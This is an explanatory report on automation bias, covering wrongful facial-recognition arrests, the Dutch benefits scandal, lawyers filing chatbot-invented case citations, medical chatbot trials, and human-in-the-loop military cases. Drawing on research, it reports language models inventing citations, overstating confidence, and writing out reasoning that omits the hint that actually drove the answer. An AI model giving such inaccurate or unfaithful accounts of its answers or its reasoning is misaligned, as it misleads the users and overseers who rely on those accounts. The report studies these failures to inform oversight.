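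Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames police practice rather than the technology. The known cases largely support this, since even where there were signs of poor matching, police also failed to make an obvious check. Better algorithms would return fewer false candidates, but would still return innocent lookalikes whenever the culprit was missing from the database.

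The way results reach the police is also partly to blame. The investigator in Dillon's case received an email with one name and a percentage, and apparently never saw a list of candidates. That email was his interface to the system, and he could not have learned from "93% match" that a stranger could score just as highly.

People can also leave out where a result came from when they pass it on. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator told police in one county that face-recognition software had identified her, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. The detective in Osorio's case wrote that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools". A judge cannot tell from such phrases that the identification needs checking, much as Captain Rogers could not tell from a spoken report which display, if any, his colleague had looked at.

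The police departments in both Jacksonville Beach and Florence had written rules that officers should treat a match only as a lead. According to News From The States, the sheriff of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search for Dillon, had said publicly that he would throw out an officer who offered a match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The correct interpretation was therefore available, but the Jacksonville Beach rule gave the officer little help in acting on it because it didn't specify what he had to check before seeking a warrant.

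### The Dutch tax agency's risk score

In 2013 the Dutch tax agency began using an algorithm to score benefit applications for risk and label some as potentially fraudulent. It wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. The country's data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the agency's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the scandal helped bring down the Dutch government in 2021.

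An official made the final decision on whether an application was suspicious, but managers had deliberately given that official as little information as possible. The system showed only whether it had classified the application as suspicious, with no reasons or evidence.

This is arguably misplaced reliance. A risk score measures how closely an application resembles past fraud, and an official who treats it as evidence of guilt relies on it for more than it measures. If officials had understood "suspicious" to mean only that an application needed a closer look, an honest family might have faced a delay rather than an accusation.

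But the label was also a poor guide to where to look for fraud. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups of 10,000 applicants each include 100 fraudsters, and a system catches 80 of them in each group. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest applicants in one group and 15 per cent in the other, about 14 per cent of the flagged applicants in the first group will be fraudsters, but only 5 per cent in the second. The same label can therefore indicate a very different likelihood of fraud depending on a person's nationality, and an official who sees only the label cannot correct for the difference.

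The algorithm was also partly out of date. The agency had built its checks in response to fraud by Bulgarian criminals, who later changed their methods. Many people who worked with the system knew this, but the agency did not update the model.

The Dutch system is therefore a poor example of users misunderstanding a system that works as designed. It may have met its specification, since managers had chosen to show officials so little, but understanding the output better would not have solved the problem. An official who fully understood the label would have known not to trust it, but would still have needed separate evidence to tell an honest applicant from a fraudulent one, such as records showing that a family had lived at its stated address and paid taxes for years. The main problem was that the system was bad, and its managers made the damage worse by hiding the evidence that could have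 exposed its errors.

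## What do people misunderstand about a language model's answer?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives its users reasons in full sentences, whereas the Dutch officials saw a label without any reasons. The model's sentences read much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training on a very large amount of writing, and then on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. The model doesn't look up facts unless developers have connected it to a search engine or a database, as many now have.

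Suppose a model is writing the volume number in a reference to a court decision. For a famous case, it might give the correct number a probability of 95 per cent. For an obscure one, it might spread the probability over dozens of numbers, with 4 per cent on the most likely one. Either way, it prints one number in the standard format. The user doesn't see the probability, so fluent wording is poor evidence that the fact has been checked.

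### A lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a search engine

The first well-known case of invented citations was Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. In March 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited several decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz, one of the lawyers, had written it with the help of ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. His firm did not subscribe to either of the two main legal databases, and the one it used gave limited access to federal cases at the time.

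Schwartz's belief helps to explain how he reacted when he searched for the full text of one decision, "Varghese", and could not find it. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), he told the court that he had thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that the case might be unpublished or hard to get. A document returned by a search engine exists, so he treated the failed search as a problem with access. He had mistaken text that ChatGPT composed for text that it had found.

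"Varghese" looked like a real decision. Its citation was to a real series of law reports, its docket number belonged to a real but unrelated case, and the judges it listed were real. But it began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". A lawyer who read the excerpt carefully would have had good reason to doubt it.

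Schwartz had an interest in appearing naive, and Castel didn't believe everything he said. The airline's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, but Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca did not begin to admit the truth until 25 May. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, partly by consciously avoiding the facts. The misunderstanding therefore explains the first filing better than it explains the ten-week delay.

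LoDuca had signed the brief after reviewing it only for style, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes made a similar mistake when he accepted a report because he knew the people making it.

### Whether an invented citation is a malfunction

An invented citation clearly satisfies this report's second criterion, that users misunderstood the output, because a lawyer who knew that ChatGPT could make up a case would have looked it up. People disagree about whether it satisfies the first, that the system met its specification.

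One view is that language models make things up as an ordinary result of their design. The same calculation produces both real and invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects such cases, told AFP that legal citations always have the same format, so a model can easily follow the template and generate a fake one (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

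The opposing view is that a false answer is a failure whatever process produced it, because people use chatbots to get answers. Developers work hard to reduce made-up answers, which suggests they regard them as defects. They also warn users that answers may be wrong, but a warning does not make false answers acceptable, just as a warning in a car's manual would not make bad brakes acceptable.

The answer probably depends on the product. In early 2023, ChatGPT was a general chatbot with no function for retrieving court decisions, so the first view fits Mata better. But a tool sold to lawyers for finding authorities fails its most basic requirement when it cites a case that doesn't exist. Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant documents and the model then writes from them. They still invent material at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according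 to a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Charlotin's database lists two specialist legal products, CoCounsel and LexisNexis, as the tools used in three American cases from April 2026. Those lawyers had a better excuse than Schwartz for believing that the software had found real cases. The courts still imposed penalties of $1,001 to $2,500.

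### Lawyers who already knew the risk

Charlotin's database contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it had 1,398. On 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that writes about legal AI. The total has tripled in less than ten months. Growth seems to have been steady during 2026, at around 160 decisions a month both before and after May, compared with an average of about 53 a month in 2025.

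Like the known wrongful arrests, these figures can't show how common the error is, because they count only decisions in which a court dealt with invented material. They also depend on how alert judges are and how many people send examples to Charlotin.

Many of the people involved are not lawyers. Of the 50 most recent entries in early May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves. They are less likely than a lawyer to know that a citation needs checking, or how to check it. Most of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms, according to an analysis of 114 American cases by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school. This fits what Schwartz said about his firm's limited database, although these lawyers may also have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake.

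Invented legal authorities have also reached arbitrators and judges. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI.

By 2026 it had become hard to believe lawyers who said they did not know that AI could invent cases. In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000. The partner said she knew that AI could "hallucinate" but did not understand that it could generate fake case law. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, she was one of several lawyers at the firm who had published articles on the dangers of unverified AI, and another court had already sanctioned her for at least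 12 invalid citations. She also said that she expected other partners to review the brief. They did, but the lead lawyer did not think his review included reading the cases.

Some lawyers relied on the model to check its own work. In the Southern District of New York, Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). A lawyer in Louisiana learned from his clerk that a draft contained false quotations, asked Claude to correct them, and filed the result unread. Both lawyers knew that a draft could contain mistakes, so their error was closer to misplaced reliance than to misunderstanding. Unless a model can open the cases, its review of its own citations is not independent evidence that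 they are accurate.

The penalties have grown. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, so the client lost the case. In October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to another lawyer involved. One state has amended its court rules to require each filing to include verification that the authorities it cites exist. *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* (Muyskens, 2026) reported that in November a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to withdraw sanctions that included removing a lawyer from a case.

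### Correct medical answers that people did not use

A lawyer can usually check in a few minutes whether a case exists, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no equally quick way to check the answer. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32 per cent of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other professional.

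The closest experimental parallel to the Vincennes is a randomised trial led from Oxford by Bean and colleagues, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025. Participants worked through medical scenarios written by three doctors and reviewed by four others. They had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as looking after themselves at home or going to hospital. Some used a language model to help them and some did not. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, report these results:

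| Task | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the condition | 95% correct | 34% correct |
| Choose what to do | 56% correct | 44% correct |

People who used a model did no better than people who did not. Most of the medical knowledge the models showed when tested alone did not inform the participants' decisions.

Raman and colleagues reanalysed the trial's data to find where the accuracy on conditions was lost:

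1. With a complete scenario written by doctors, the models were right 95 per cent of the time.
2. With a single message written by a participant, they were right 83 per cent of the time, a loss of 12 points.
3. In a conversation of several messages, they were right 64 per cent of the time, a loss of another 19 points.
4. The participants' own final answers were right 34 per cent of the time, a loss of another 30 points.

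In the second and third steps, the problem was mostly that the output had got worse, not that users misunderstood it. Patients don't know which details a diagnosis depends on, and a model can only work with what they type. The last step is a better example of misunderstanding. If the 64 and 34 per cent describe the same conversations, in at least 30 of every 100 the model gave the right condition and the participant gave a wrong one. The number would be higher if some participants were right when the model was wrong.

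The split between the steps is approximate. Raman and colleagues note that the contributions of the second and third steps depend on the order in which one removes the assumptions, and that the numbers may not generalise to other settings. The data also can't show why participants dropped the right answer. They may have overlooked it among other suggestions, or noticed it and not believed it.

The result for choosing what to do is much weaker evidence of misunderstanding. The models were right only 56 per cent of the time on their own, so even a participant who followed them perfectly would often have chosen wrongly. This limit seems common. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* and found that language models chose the right level of care 58 to 76 per cent of the time, while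 laypeople without help did so 47 to 62 per cent of the time. The ranges overlap, so some people would gain little from a model even if they understood everything it wrote.

Newer products can still give the wrong advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The study collected 960 responses to scenarios written by doctors and found that the tool under-rated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies. The tool recognised strokes, but told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to be examined within a day or two. Users who understood and followed that advice would have been in more danger than those who ignored it, so these failures are not examples of users misunderstanding a system that works as designed.

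How the advice is arranged also affects whether people can use it. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a dizzy user who receives a long reply full of relevant medical information. The user needs to answer a question that would clarify the symptoms, but it comes at the very end, where it is hard to pick out, as the altitude figures were on the Aegis read-out.

A user who reads a clear warning such as "consult a doctor before taking this" can't tell whether it reflects something in their symptoms or a policy that applies to nearly everyone. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with people who used a chatbot for health questions, found that the chatbot usually added cautions when it discussed medicines but tended to encourage diagnostic tests. Cautions about medicines protect patients and also limit developers' legal exposure. Across the models compared, the share of medicines recommended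 without reservation ranged from 10 to 56 per cent.

A model might reduce misunderstandings by asking more questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that asks for missing details before it answers, and participants in a blinded comparison rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. Higher ratings don't prove that people make better decisions, though. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who didn't know the source of the answers rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

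### How sure an answer sounds

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how far users' confidence in an answer differs from the model's own. They calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which ordinary users never see. They showed participants the question, the model's answer and an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Across the two main experiments, 301 people each judged answers to 40 questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all of which are now old models.

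One measure was expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy. The researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |confidence − accuracy|,

where n is the number of answers in a group and N the total. Suppose a person is 90 per cent confident in 60 answers, of which 60 per cent are correct, and 50 per cent confident in 40 others, of which half are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. Participants had a much larger error than the models did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they thought the answers were more reliable than they were.

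The other measure is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' probabilities gave 75 to 78 per cent, but the participants' judgements gave only 59 to 60. Most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful did not reach the users.

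Longer explanations made users more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. With GPT-3.5, for example, the long ones had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and those that gave only an answer and a degree of certainty about nine. Participants scored 54 per cent at telling right answers from wrong with the long explanations and 57 per cent with the shortest.

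The finding about overconfidence should be treated with some caution. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is right nine times in ten could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. This objection applies less to the finding that users can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because that finding depends on which answers they trusted more, not on how much they trusted them overall.

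Participants sensibly had less confidence in answers that expressed doubt, such as those beginning "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed substantially. This was a simulation using existing data, so it doesn't show how people would react to a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence in everyday use.

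Judging confidence better also did not lead participants to more correct answers. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look elsewhere, but these participants had only their own knowledge and the model's response.

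Nobody seems to have repeated the user side of the experiment with 2026 models. Several studies have tested the models themselves, usually by asking them to state how confident they are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models stated 88 per cent confidence on average but were right 79 per cent of the time, and the gap widened on harder questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight of its models overconfident on one set of questions. On another set, the best-calibrated model, Claude Sonnet 5, was overconfident by 10 points, and the largest gap was nearly 60. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

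The confidence a model states is different from the token probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used, and these results suggest that it is less reliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* offers a possible reason. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if people prefer answers that sound confident, training may make models sound more confident than their accuracy justifies.

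### Reasoning written for the user to read

Many models now write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Some products show users these steps or a summary of them. The steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it describes what actually determined the answer.

The explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments could not have been faithful in this sense, because the researchers took the model's most probable answer first and only then prompted it again to explain that answer. Longer explanations still raised participants' confidence.

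When a model writes its steps before its answer, researchers test whether those steps are faithful by asking a question twice, once on its own and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason this way mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

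The 80 per cent figure covers only cases in which researchers planted a hint and the model used it, so it doesn't mean that 80 per cent of all displayed reasoning is false. If hints changed one answer in ten, for example, and the model failed to mention four-fifths of those hints, 8 per cent of all its explanations would leave out the real cause of the answer. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory, because users often suggest an answer in the way they phrase a question.

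Other tests check whether the answer depends on the written steps at all: researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence from such tests that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, especially in larger models. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing steps long after their answer is settled. So a user may read a page of careful deliberation that had no effect on the answer.

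However, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier comparison found that the stated reasoning of three reasoning models was substantially more faithful than that of similar models without reasoning training. The comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. Reasoning also tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. The steps a model writes out for a calculation it can't do at once are therefore probably a better guide to how it reached its answer than the reasons it gives for recommending one job applicant over another.

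These experiments all test models, so they don't measure how many users believe the displayed steps faithfully record how the model reached its answer, or whether those users make worse decisions. A reader can also find the steps useful without believing that they caused the answer, because a wrong formula in them is still a reason to doubt the result.

### What better models would change

Better models will probably invent fewer citations, particularly if they can look up each case before citing it. But a brief can cite many cases, so even a low error rate can leave many briefs with an invented citation. If one citation in 100 were invented, independently of the others, a brief with 60 citations would have a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one invention. At one in 1,000, the chance would be about 6 per cent. Lawyers might also check less as errors became rarer, and then a larger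 share of the remaining errors would reach the court.

In the medical trial, a better model is most likely to reduce the losses that occurred before the model answered, because it can ask for details a patient left out. The final 30 points depend more on people. If the model's answer was already right, knowing more medicine wouldn't recover those points, although putting the most important advice first could help.

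Readers tend to trust longer explanations, and more accurate models won't change that, though the tendency would do less harm if fewer answers were wrong. Developers could also shorten the answers or match their wording to the model's confidence, but the mixed results for newer models suggest that more capable models aren't automatically well calibrated.

Displayed reasoning could become less faithful as models improve. If models rely on written steps mainly for problems they find difficult, a more capable model will rely on them for fewer problems. It may still write out steps it doesn't rely on, and those steps may be better written.

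## Does leaving the decision to a human prevent the error?

Letting a person make the final decision is a common safeguard against a machine's mistakes, but it can fail. People made the final decision on the Vincennes and in all the wrongful arrests. Psychologists have been measuring how often the safeguard fails since the 1990s.

Researchers look for two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot overlooks an engine fire because no alarm sounded. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alarm.

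### Students with a fallible assistant

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a very simple simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half also had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

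Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the same screen showed a correct gauge or map.

The computer still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. On the 88 events that the computer handled correctly, it added about 11 correct responses, or 0.127 per event. On the 12 that it got wrong, it cost about six, or 0.516 per event. If students behaved in the same way whatever the computer's error rate *p*, it would stop helping when

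0.127 × (1 − *p*) = 0.516 × *p*, so *p* ≈ 0.20.

By this estimate, a computer that was wrong about fewer than one event in five would be worth having. But the calculation counts all mistakes as equally serious, which is reasonable when people are pressing buttons in a laboratory but not when missiles are involved.

The students relied on the computer even though they underestimated its accuracy. It handled 94 per cent of announcements correctly, but they put the figure at about 81 per cent. They knew it made mistakes and had better information in front of them. They relied on it wrongly without misreading its output, and telling people that a machine is fallible will probably not prevent this.

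Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display gave a false warning of an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs to check. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

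Adding a second person did not reduce errors in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so a partner who only had to check might be more useful, but the other people in the room on a warship usually have jobs of their own. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction also made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

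### Aircraft identification with an AI adviser

Skitka's students received instructions in the middle of a busy task. An intelligence analyst may instead form a view before hearing what a machine recommends. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this situation with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and were told that this adviser had either been tested extensively or was still being tested. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

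Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much and that more knowledge corrects this. The estimate for people with the most background is uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

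A changed answer may also correct a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to defer to an adviser with "extensive testing". The experiment therefore shows who defers to an AI more clearly than who defers too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, who took the same test. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier images, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The researchers suggest that military education may have helped, but they can't show it, because they tested the cadets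 in 2025 and the comparison group in 2022, and the comparison group came from nine countries.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups neglected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. They classify about 45 per cent of trials as rejections of correct advice from the AI, for cadets and public alike. This figure is probably much too high. The researchers describe counting only trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. But each cadet saw five easier images, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about

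236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

such trials in total, whether or not the AI disagreed. The analysis includes 516. It seems to cover nearly all the trials, and many cadets who "rejected" correct advice had probably given the correct answer already and had nothing to change.

### Following right and wrong advice

A human check on a machine is valuable only if the person follows the machine's advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed 75.3 per cent of an aid's correct recommendations for manoeuvres and 56.6 per cent of its wrong ones. A more transparent version of the aid made no significant difference to how often they followed wrong recommendations. Other studies give better evidence that people under-use good advice, including the medical trial in which chatbots usually identified the condition and their users usually did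 not.

Experience helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
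|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have scored unaided. A product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases might also lose doctors' trust in normal use.

People make these errors on easy tasks too. The medical students in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* accepted false alerts 65.8 per cent of the time in simple cases and 51.7 per cent in complex ones. Pressure and difficulty may worsen automation bias in some settings, but they don't seem to be necessary for it.

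In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, by contrast, 21 endoscopists judged videos of lesions from real colonoscopies with and without an AI. They followed the AI more when it was correct, apparently by weighing its reliability in each case against their own. The doctors and the AI together did better than either alone. A human check can therefore work well, at least when specialists can see the evidence themselves and have time to consider it.

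A check can fail because the person did not look at the other evidence, looked and dismissed it, or looked without taking it in. An order to check addresses only the failure to look. The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes could have obeyed such an order, glanced at a five-digit altitude, and still not noticed that it was rising.

### How people and AI perform together

The result of any one experiment depends heavily on the task and on how often the designers made the machine give wrong answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the analysis comes close to directly testing whether leaving the decision to a human prevents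 the error.

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

The result depended strongly on which partner was better. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same experimental design for different tasks:

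| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A rough calculation shows how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. Assume that the two make mistakes independently and that the final answer is always one of theirs. For hotel reviews, exactly one of them will be right in

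0.73 × 0.45 + 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 48 per cent

of cases. To reach their overall score, people must have picked the right answer in about six out of ten of those cases. They would have been right in nearly seven out of ten by always deferring to the AI. For birds, they must have picked correctly almost nine times out of ten, when always trusting themselves would have succeeded about six times.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This would be a problem for anyone who relies on human oversight, because organisations often buy an AI for tasks it does better than their staff, who may then be worse at judging when to trust it.

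Many of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, using 420 papers published up to October 2026. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents carried out the new review, from searching for papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The second comparison also rests on just 171 of the 1,955 results. Even so, the two reviews reached similar results from almost entirely different sets of studies.

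These averages may underestimate what people could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the papers from the 2024 review and found that in most of them, participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, for example from being told afterwards whether they had been right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave such feedback. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also received feedback and worse results when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so the reanalysis can't show that feedback caused these differences.

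### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Vincennes's system measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew reported it wrongly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, made the opposite mistake. Their batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

According to Breaking Defense, the computer identified a British jet as hostile and the operator did not override the computer before it fired, so both crewmen died. The Army then ordered its batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and unintentionally switched it back on, and a US Navy pilot died.

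In automatic mode, Patriot fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the targets, but a person has to order the attack. Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents and that a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. This doesn't entirely match the Breaking Defense account. The difference matters because an operator who approves a launch has made a decision, which is hardly true of one who only has a few seconds to stop it.

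The Patriot case therefore resembles the Post Office case, since in both the output was wrong and the users accepted it. An operator who knew that the label could be wrong might have asked for other evidence before firing, if there was time.

The operators had reasons to trust Patriot. It had earned a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War, and official guidance made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave little time to react. Critics of the Army's training said it emphasised drills over judgement. But the operators' trust was only part of the explanation. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures and found that the system's displays, software and operating procedures were poorly suited to the mission.

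### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can build a bias into the way it uses a machine. Both systems can identify aircraft, recommend targets, and fire without further human action. The Army preferred to let Patriot operate automatically. The Navy had several sailors work on identifying each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it alone, and taught them that the equipment could be wrong.

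| | Patriot, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system had | A wrong label: allied aircraft marked as hostile | The right altitude: an airliner climbing |
| What the users did | Accepted the label | Reported a descent |
| Likely effect of trusting the machine less | Fewer wrong attacks | No help with the altitude, and possibly harm |
| Likely effect of trusting the machine more | No help, and possibly harm | A better chance of seeing the climb |

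The two accidents show that neither trusting the machine nor questioning it is a safe general rule. Training based only on the Vincennes might lead crews to trust the machine too much, as in the Patriot accident, while training based only on the Patriot accident might lead them to trust it too little.

The comparison is much weaker evidence that organisational habits caused these errors, because it involves two services in different wars, 15 years apart. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. Kahn and colleagues also repeat the mistaken claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The two errors were opposite only in regard to altitude, since the crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 came partly from trusting a machine.

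The manual also shows that distrust of equipment need not make people cautious. It warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under this rule, a sailor who knows that the equipment may have failed might still have to treat an airliner as hostile.

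### Danzig's case against relying on the operator

Richard Danzig, the former Navy Secretary, argued in 2018 that a human "in the loop" offers much less protection than officials claim, telling Breaking Defense that "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think". By the time a decision reaches the operator, it may be too late to correct earlier errors. The operator also sees the battle largely through the machine's own sensors and software, so is not an independent check on them. If an AI mistakes builders carrying pipes for insurgents carrying rocket launchers, the person approving the strike may see only the AI's label.

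Danzig also pointed to Germany in 1914. The Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, and his generals told him that changing the mobilisation plan would throw the army into chaos. He had the authority to decide but no alternative that his staff considered workable. An officer who has two minutes to decide and sees only one recommendation on a screen may be in a similar position.

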